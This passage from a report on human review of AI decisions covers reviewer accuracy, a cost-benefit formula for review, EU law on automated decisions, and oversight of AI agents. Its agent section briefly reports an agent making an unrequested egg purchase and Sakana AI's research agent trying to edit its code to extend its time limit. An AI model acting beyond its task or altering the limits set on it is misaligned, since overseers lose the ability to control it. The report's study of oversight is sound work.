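When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer more often in the domain where it was less often right. They switched 54% of the time for heart disease, where the AI was right in 53% of these disagreements, and 38% of the time for football, where it was right in 69%.

Combining these figures with participants' final accuracy gives both rates for each domain. Participants rejected about 46% of both the wrong and the right advice on heart disease, and about 63% of the wrong advice and 62% of the right advice on football. They were more willing to override the AI in football, but they could not tell right advice from wrong in either domain. Their higher correction rate in football therefore does not show that they were better at reviewing those predictions.

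Preferences may also have depended on the domain. Participants chose experts alone more often for heart disease (37%) than for football (28%), but the difference was not statistically significant in a direct test. If the difference is real, people wanted human expertise more for medical advice than for football advice, but questioned the medical advice less.

### Whether demand is highest where review works best

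The available rates come from very different reviewers and tasks.

| Output under review | Reviewers | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal checks on debt cases | Trained law students | Most | About 3% to 7% (implied) |
| Ratings of teaching videos | Experts | 44% | 10% |
| Emissions figures | Online workers | 31% to 82%, by type of error | 79% for the hardest table |
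| Predictions of heart disease | Members of the public | 46% (implied) | 46% (implied) |
| Predictions of football results | Members of the public | 63% (implied) | 62% (implied) |

Review worked best when reviewers could check the output against a document. The law students had the creditor's files, and the online workers did well when they could see the correct figure. Review worked worst when people lacked the knowledge they needed or had to predict something they couldn't look up, such as whether a patient had heart disease. The professionals in the JRC experiment also had to predict, and their choices were no better than chance.

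In surveys, people tend to want the most human involvement in decisions that are hard to check in this way, such as releasing a prisoner or choosing whom to hire. Experienced users of AI agents likewise thought the most serious failures were among the hardest to notice. Demand may therefore be highest where reviewers are least able to catch errors, but this is only a hypothesis, because none of these experiments measured how much oversight people wanted for the task the reviewers performed. The poor results for heart disease also come from members of the public, and a cardiologist with a full patient record might do much better.

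Even if the hypothesis is right, people may have good reasons to want a human involved. For example, job seekers' preference for human involvement did not grow with the AI's error rate, so they may want fair treatment more than they want errors corrected.

Only two of these experiments used the same procedure in two domains, and each had one task per domain. Neither found that reviewers were clearly better at catching errors in one domain than in the other. In the experiment on heart disease and football, people's willingness to override the AI differed between domains. In the JRC experiment, the main difference was in their opinion of the AI. The domain may therefore be a weaker predictor of how well review will work than what the reviewer has to check and what evidence is available.

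There is even less evidence about decision stage. In all these experiments, the AI analysed information or recommended an option, and a person then decided. None tested a reviewer who monitors an AI that makes or carries out decisions by itself. Such a reviewer might check more carefully because nobody else will catch a mistake, or pay less attention because most cases need no response. The public objects most strongly to AI that decides alone, but these experiments can't show how well a person would monitor such a system.

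## What the findings justify in the design of oversight

A hospital might learn that 80% of its patients want a doctor to check an AI's treatment decisions. It would still have to decide whether to make the check compulsory, how thorough it should be and what to do if the doctors miss most of the errors. Survey results can inform these choices only when combined with facts about the review and a judgement about whose wishes should count.

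### From a preference to a requirement

The finding that people want more review in a given domain or stage justifies requiring it there only if several premises hold. Their answers must reflect what they would want if they understood how the system and the review work. They must have some claim to be heard, as patients do about their own treatment. The review must provide what they want from it, whether that is fewer mistakes, a hearing or a person who is accountable for the result. Its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, including those for other people, such as patients who wait longer because doctors are busy checking outputs. A rule that treats final decisions differently in medicine and lending also requires that the difference in demand be real and large enough to matter.

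Demand for human oversight deserves most weight where people can't avoid the decision-maker. A borrower who dislikes one bank's procedure may find another bank, but a benefits claimant or a defendant can't choose another authority. If most people under an authority's power consider its procedure unacceptable, the authority has a reason to change it even if the procedure is accurate.

Demand for oversight can also indicate harms that accuracy figures don't measure. Gaube and colleagues list degrading treatment among the risks of AI, alongside discrimination and loss of privacy, and a correct decision can still be degrading if nobody listened to the person it concerns. Job seekers preferred a right of appeal whatever the error rate, which fits this concern. Appeals also have a practical use, because the person affected often knows something that isn't in the file. The EDPS gives the example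 of welfare claimants whose income records conflict or who have no documents to prove their hardship, and recommends that the system pass such cases to a person.

Demand for human oversight is a weaker guide to design when it comes from unfamiliarity with AI. People who have used AI for a task tend to want more of that task automated, though this may be because people who disliked using it stopped. Demand for oversight could therefore change quickly, but a legal requirement based on it may stay in place for decades.

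Rules can also provide the "human to check" that survey respondents ask for without helping the people affected, as cases in Poland and Australia show. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's public employment services used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisors had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme (2016–2019) compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their performance targets rewarded volume, and many notices went out without a proper check.

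This kind of review can be worse than no review. The EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect a person to catch its mistakes. Gaube and colleagues add that the reviewer can be blamed for failures that the designers or the organisation caused.

People's demand for human oversight is better evidence of what oversight should achieve than of how to achieve it. Patients know whether they mind having no one to talk to, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a second doctor would notice a wrong dose. A survey meant to inform a rule should ask what people want the reviewer to do for them. People who want to be heard may be better served by an appeal to someone with time to listen, and people who want fewer errors may be better served by more testing before a system is released.

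### What review is worth in an average case

Whether review reduces harm is partly a matter of arithmetic. The average value of having a person review one AI output is

V = p·q·h − (1 − p)·w·k − c

Here p is the AI's error rate, q is the reviewer's correction rate, and h is the harm averted by each correction. The spoiling rate is w, k is the harm from spoiling one correct output, and c is the cost of reviewing one case. The first term is the gain from corrections, and the second is the loss from overturning correct outputs. Harms and costs have to be in the same units.

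The result can differ between decision stages. In one hypothetical case, the AI screens applications, and in another it makes the final decision.

| | Screening | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (p) | 10% | 5% |
| Share of errors corrected (q) | 50% | 20% |
| Harm averted by a correction (h) | 20 | 100 |
| Share of correct outputs spoiled (w) | 2% | 2% |
| Harm from spoiling an output (k) | 20 | 100 |
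| Cost of review (c) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gain from corrections | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Loss from spoiled outputs | 0.36 | 1.90 |
| Value of review (V) | +0.14 | −2.90 |

Without review, the AI's errors cause an average harm (p·h) of 2 units per case at screening and 5 at the final decision. People who ask for more protection at the final decision are therefore right that the danger is greater there. But in 1,000 final decisions, this reviewer corrects 10 errors and changes 19 correct outputs to wrong ones. V would be −0.9 even if the review cost nothing, so cheaper review would not solve the problem.

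A more accurate reviewer would make review worthwhile. If the reviewer corrected 60% of errors and spoiled only 0.5% of correct outputs, V would rise to about +0.5. Review might also become worthwhile if it covered fewer cases. For example, if the AI's confidence scores were used to select a group of final decisions in which it is wrong a quarter of the time, the original reviewer would add 1.5 units per case in that group. The EDPS recommends that systems supply confidence scores, but they help with this selection only if the AI makes more errors when its confidence is low.

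Rearranging the formula gives the error rate above which review is worth its cost:

p > (w·k + c) / (q·h + w·k)

This threshold is 8.7% for screening and 18% for the final decision, so a modest improvement in the screening AI, from 10% errors to 8%, would give reviewing every case a negative value. The reviewer may also get worse as the AI gets better. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report on AI agents for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) point out that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee because users become complacent. In the formula, q would then fall along with p.

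A negative V does not justify letting the AI decide alone, because the formula compares only the AI with this review and the AI without it. An organisation could also improve the review, leave the decision to a person without AI, restrict the AI to an earlier stage or not use it at all. Even if reviewing the AI makes matters worse, an unaided official who causes 4 units of harm per decision is a better choice than an unreviewed AI that causes 5, before counting the cost of the official's time.

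### What the formula leaves out

Multiplying q by h assumes that reviewers catch serious and minor errors equally often. Suppose half the errors in final decisions cause 20 units of harm and half cause 180, so the average is still 100. A reviewer who catches 40% of the minor errors and none of the serious ones has a correction rate of 20%, as in the table, but the gain from corrections is only 0.2 units per case instead of 1.0. This could realistically happen, since experienced users of AI agents thought the most serious failures were also among the hardest to notice.

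V also leaves out any value of the procedure itself. Review of the final decision at least breaks even if being heard by a person is worth 2.9 units or more to each decision subject. That is about 3% of the harm of a wrong decision, which doesn't seem too high for someone facing the loss of a benefit. However, this value counts only if the review gives the claimant a hearing, and a reviewer who spends ten seconds on a file and never contacts the claimant doesn't provide one.

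Averages also don't show who bears the errors. The 19 spoiled decisions might all concern applicants from one minority. A reviewer who sees one case at a time could hardly notice this pattern, nor could an organisation that looked only at V.

Some effects of review appear only over time. Reviewers' corrections can help developers find and fix a recurring fault, in which case V understates the value of review. Gaube and colleagues describe an opposite effect, in which people who rely on AI lose practice and, with it, the expertise they need to oversee the AI. Average cases are also a poor guide to rare emergencies. A person who can shut down a malfunctioning system may be worth having even if they almost never improve an output.

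Finally, someone has to choose h and k. A bank may see a wrongly approved loan as the worse mistake, while an applicant is likely to think a wrongful refusal is worse. Surveys could ask the people affected how bad each mistake would be for them. Their answers would be used to estimate harm, which they have real knowledge of, while the reviewer's performance would be measured.

### How European law uses domain and stage

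Two European laws already depend on domain and decision stage, but in different ways. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in almost every field and restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with exceptions, such as contractual necessity or explicit consent. Under either exception, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

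In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Article 22 of the GDPR, which appears to cover only decision selection, can also apply to producing a score. The German credit agency SCHUFA had calculated a score for a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could have said that the lender made the decision, while the lender knew little about how the agency had calculated the score.

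The formal stage at which an AI acts doesn't settle how the law treats it, because much depends on how people use the output. The EDPS recommends a similar approach as practical advice, not as a reading of the law. It advises organisations to presume that a system decides by itself, and to oversee it accordingly, when operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

The AI Act starts from the domain. According to the National Law Review's summary, its Annex III lists high-risk uses in fields that include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI in medical devices mostly comes under the Act through product-safety law instead. Annex III covers only certain uses within each field. For example, it includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness but exempts AI that detects financial fraud.

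The decision stage matters under Article 6(3), which exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system must meet one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a finished human activity, detects patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. Cuatrecasas also reports that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exemptions narrowly. A component doesn't qualify if it belongs to a larger system whose combined output materially influences a decision about a person. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that human intervention does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category.

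In ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, a commentator emphasises a further limit on the exemption: an Annex III system is always high-risk if it profiles people. A program that sorts incoming job applications by file type might be exempt, but one that scores the applicants would not be, even if a recruiter makes every choice. In hiring and lending, the law therefore treats much information analysis like decision selection. Job seekers objected strongly only at a much later stage, when no human made the decision. The law's stricter position is still defensible, because a score can shape a decision in ways that applicants never see.

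For systems that remain high-risk, Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use, as Lauber-Rönsberg explains in the seminar report by Langer and colleagues. Autonomy roughly corresponds to decision stage and context to domain, so the article lets oversight vary with both but doesn't set a level of review for each combination. The article as adopted in 2024 also has one much more specific rule, which requires two people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. The rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

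| Provision | Role of domain | Role of stage | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Applies in almost every field | Covers automated decisions, and scores on which others rely heavily | In force, with amendments under negotiation |
| AI Act Annex III | Lists high-risk uses by field | Describes some uses by what the AI does | Duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 6(3) | Applies only to uses in Annex III | Exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
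| AI Act Article 14 | Takes account of the context of use | Takes account of the system's autonomy | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products |

The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties were due to begin for Annex III systems in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market before the new dates must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt its final guidelines on Article 6 by the end of 2026.

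The amendment also moves the Act further towards sector-specific rules. For some regulated products, the Commission can now limit the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight, where the product's own safety law gives equivalent protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The amendment exempts machinery from the Act's main requirements, and the Commission must add equivalent ones to the machinery regulation by August 2028.

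Article 22 of the GDPR may also change. The Commission proposed to make automated decisions easier, which AK Europa criticised as a departure from the general ban. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text no longer contained this change. The member states settled their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and were next due to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

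### One rule or many

A uniform rule, such as human approval of every significant AI decision, is easy to understand and hard to evade by relabelling a system. It also fits the finding that people in many fields prefer a human to have final authority. But it takes as much of reviewers' time for a parking fine as for a prison release, and it may require review where V is negative. The rule makes difficult cases less safe if routine approvals leave reviewers no time for them.

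Rules set by domain can reflect professional norms and large differences in what people will accept. They also make it easier to specify who is competent to review, since a radiologist and a loan officer need different training. Their weakness is that each domain includes very different tasks. Americans were far more open to AI translating for patients than to AI handling insurance claims, so a single rule for healthcare would be too strict for translation, too lax for claims, or both.

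Separate oversight rules for each combination of domain and decision stage could fit the risks more closely, but six domains and four stages make 24 combinations. Companies would gain from describing a system as preparatory, and regulators would have to check how people use each output in practice. The rules would also need evidence that the combinations differ from one another, and there is less evidence for this than for differences between domains or between stages.

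Suppose a survey finds that moving from screening to a final decision raises demand by 12 points more in medicine than in lending, with a standard error of 6. The result is just significant, and a regulator might want to require a second reviewer for medical decisions only. But if true interactions are usually small, this one is probably an overestimate. When true interactions vary around zero with a standard deviation g, the best estimate from an observed interaction d with standard error s is

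d × g² / (g² + s²)

If g is 4 points, the best estimate is 12 × 16/52, or about 3.7 points. If a second survey of the same size also found 12 points, the combined estimate would rise to about 5.6. A regulator who would justify a separate rule only by a difference of at least 5 points should therefore wait for the second survey. The value of g is uncertain, but the few available experiments suggest that interactions in what people want are usually modest. The second survey should also use new scenarios, because one scenario can't represent a whole domain.

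If the difference is real, people may be harmed while regulators wait. But severe and often irreversible harm is enough to justify strict review in any field, so a regulator doesn't need a survey interaction to require it for a decision such as withdrawing treatment. An order to evict a family or deport someone deserves similar care for the same reason.

On present evidence, the most defensible design is a common minimum of oversight across domains, with further safeguards that depend on the consequences of an error. The minimum could include telling people that an AI contributed to a decision about them and letting them reach someone with the power to change it. A reviewer would also check decisions before they take effect where an error would be serious and hard to undo, and where the reviewer has enough information to catch it. Where a reviewer can't catch it, other safeguards would be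 needed, such as stricter testing or a limit on what the AI may do. The domain would still determine who reviews decisions and what counts as a good one.

Oversight can also take forms other than checking each case. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers look for faults across many cases, and compliance oversight, in which someone enforces legal and contractual duties. A radiologist can correct one report, but a gradual decline in an AI's accuracy or a bias against one group may show up only across many reports. In CV screening, which involves many cases that each reveal little, systemic oversight may protect applicants better than a quick look at every score. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight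 and that each might leave the work to the other, so adding a reviewer can weaken oversight if nobody defines each person's duties.

### When an agent runs the stages together

Oversight rules that vary by stage are hardest to apply to AI agents, which may go through all four stages many times in one task. Passi and Singh observe that users delegate discretion as well as action to an agent, because it decides how to pursue the goal. Failures can arise when the agent turns the goal into a plan or carries out the plan. Their evidence comes largely from fieldwork with a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents, so it shows how oversight can fail but not how often it does elsewhere.

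One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used a single fly to represent all of them, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. By chance, the result was close enough to the right answer to pass the test. Someone who reviewed only the output would have approved it. The correction rate for an agent therefore depends on which parts of the work the reviewer can see.

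Showing the reviewer everything does not solve the problem, because the full record can take too long to read. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. The laboratory's lead researcher had a quicker check for another task, classifying a walking fly's leg movements. The left and right legs should alternate, so a simple graph showed whether the data still made sense. Such a check can raise q while keeping c low, but designing it requires knowing the subject well. It can also miss subtler errors, such as labels that are all off by one video frame.

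Passi and Singh group oversight of agents into steering before the work, monitoring during it and auditing afterwards. Steering with instructions that cover every detail takes so much effort that delegating is no longer worthwhile, monitoring requires people to follow a system that acts faster than they can read, and an audit may come after the harm.

The unrequested purchase of eggs showed that approval rules for agents should apply to particular effects, such as spending money, deleting records or refusing someone a service, rather than to the stage of the assigned task. The Commission's draft guidelines take a similar approach by considering the combined output of an agentic system. The agent must also be unable to bypass the approval. When experiments by Sakana AI's research agent ran over their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Gaube and colleagues also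 suggest that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many agents, which might need limits built in before deployment.

### What a deployer should measure

A hospital or a bank can't tell from published averages whether its own reviewers are effective, because p, q and w all depend on the system, the staff and the cases. The organisation using the system has to measure them itself, separately for each stage at which it uses AI.

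| Quantity | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (p) | Experts judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output | Experts may disagree, or miss the same things as the AI |
| Errors corrected (q) | Compare reviewers' final decisions with the experts', and plant some errors | Planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones |
| Correct outputs spoiled (w) | Check overrides against the experts' decisions | Overrides may be too few for a precise estimate |
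| Harms (h and k) | Ask decision subjects, and follow up what happened to them | Rejected applicants often disappear from the records |
| Cost (c) | Record reviewers' time and the delay to decision subjects | Quiet weeks may not be typical |
| What people want from review | Ask decision subjects after explaining what reviewers do | People who reply may differ from those who don't |

Anyone who plants errors must make sure none of them takes effect. Each kind of task also needs its own figure for review time. The EDPS notes that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows an offence, so a time limit that suits the first task may be too short for the second.

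An audit needs a sample large enough to show whether the review is worthwhile. If an audit of 1,000 final decisions produced the rates in the invented example, and the harms and costs were known, the 95% confidence interval for V would run from about −4.0 to −1.8, and the organisation could be confident that this review does more harm than good. The same audit of screening would give an interval from about −0.2 to +0.5, which is too wide to show whether the review is worthwhile. A clear answer would take more than 5,000 cases, so a small organisation might need to pool its data with others that use the same system in the same way.

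A low override rate by itself shows little. Reviewers who accept 98% of outputs may be careless, or the AI may be right 98% of the time. To find out how much reviewers rely on the AI, an organisation could have some of them judge a random sample of cases without its output and others judge the same cases with it. If decisions follow the output even where it is wrong, the system is effectively deciding, which would matter for Article 22 as well as for safety.

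Organisations should also check whether reviewers can use their formal powers in practice. They could count how often managers reverse an override and ask staff in confidence whether overriding the system has ever caused them trouble. Passi and Singh recommend specifying in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its access or demand a rerun, and giving those people the time and training to do it. They also advise securing access to the supplier's logs before adopting a system, because organisations may not get it after something goes wrong.

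The most informative test compares oversight designs. A benefits office could randomly assign cases to its usual review or to one in which officials form their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation. It would compare both error rates, the time taken and how claimants thought they had been treated. If neither design reduced harm enough, the office would need to change what the AI is allowed to do.
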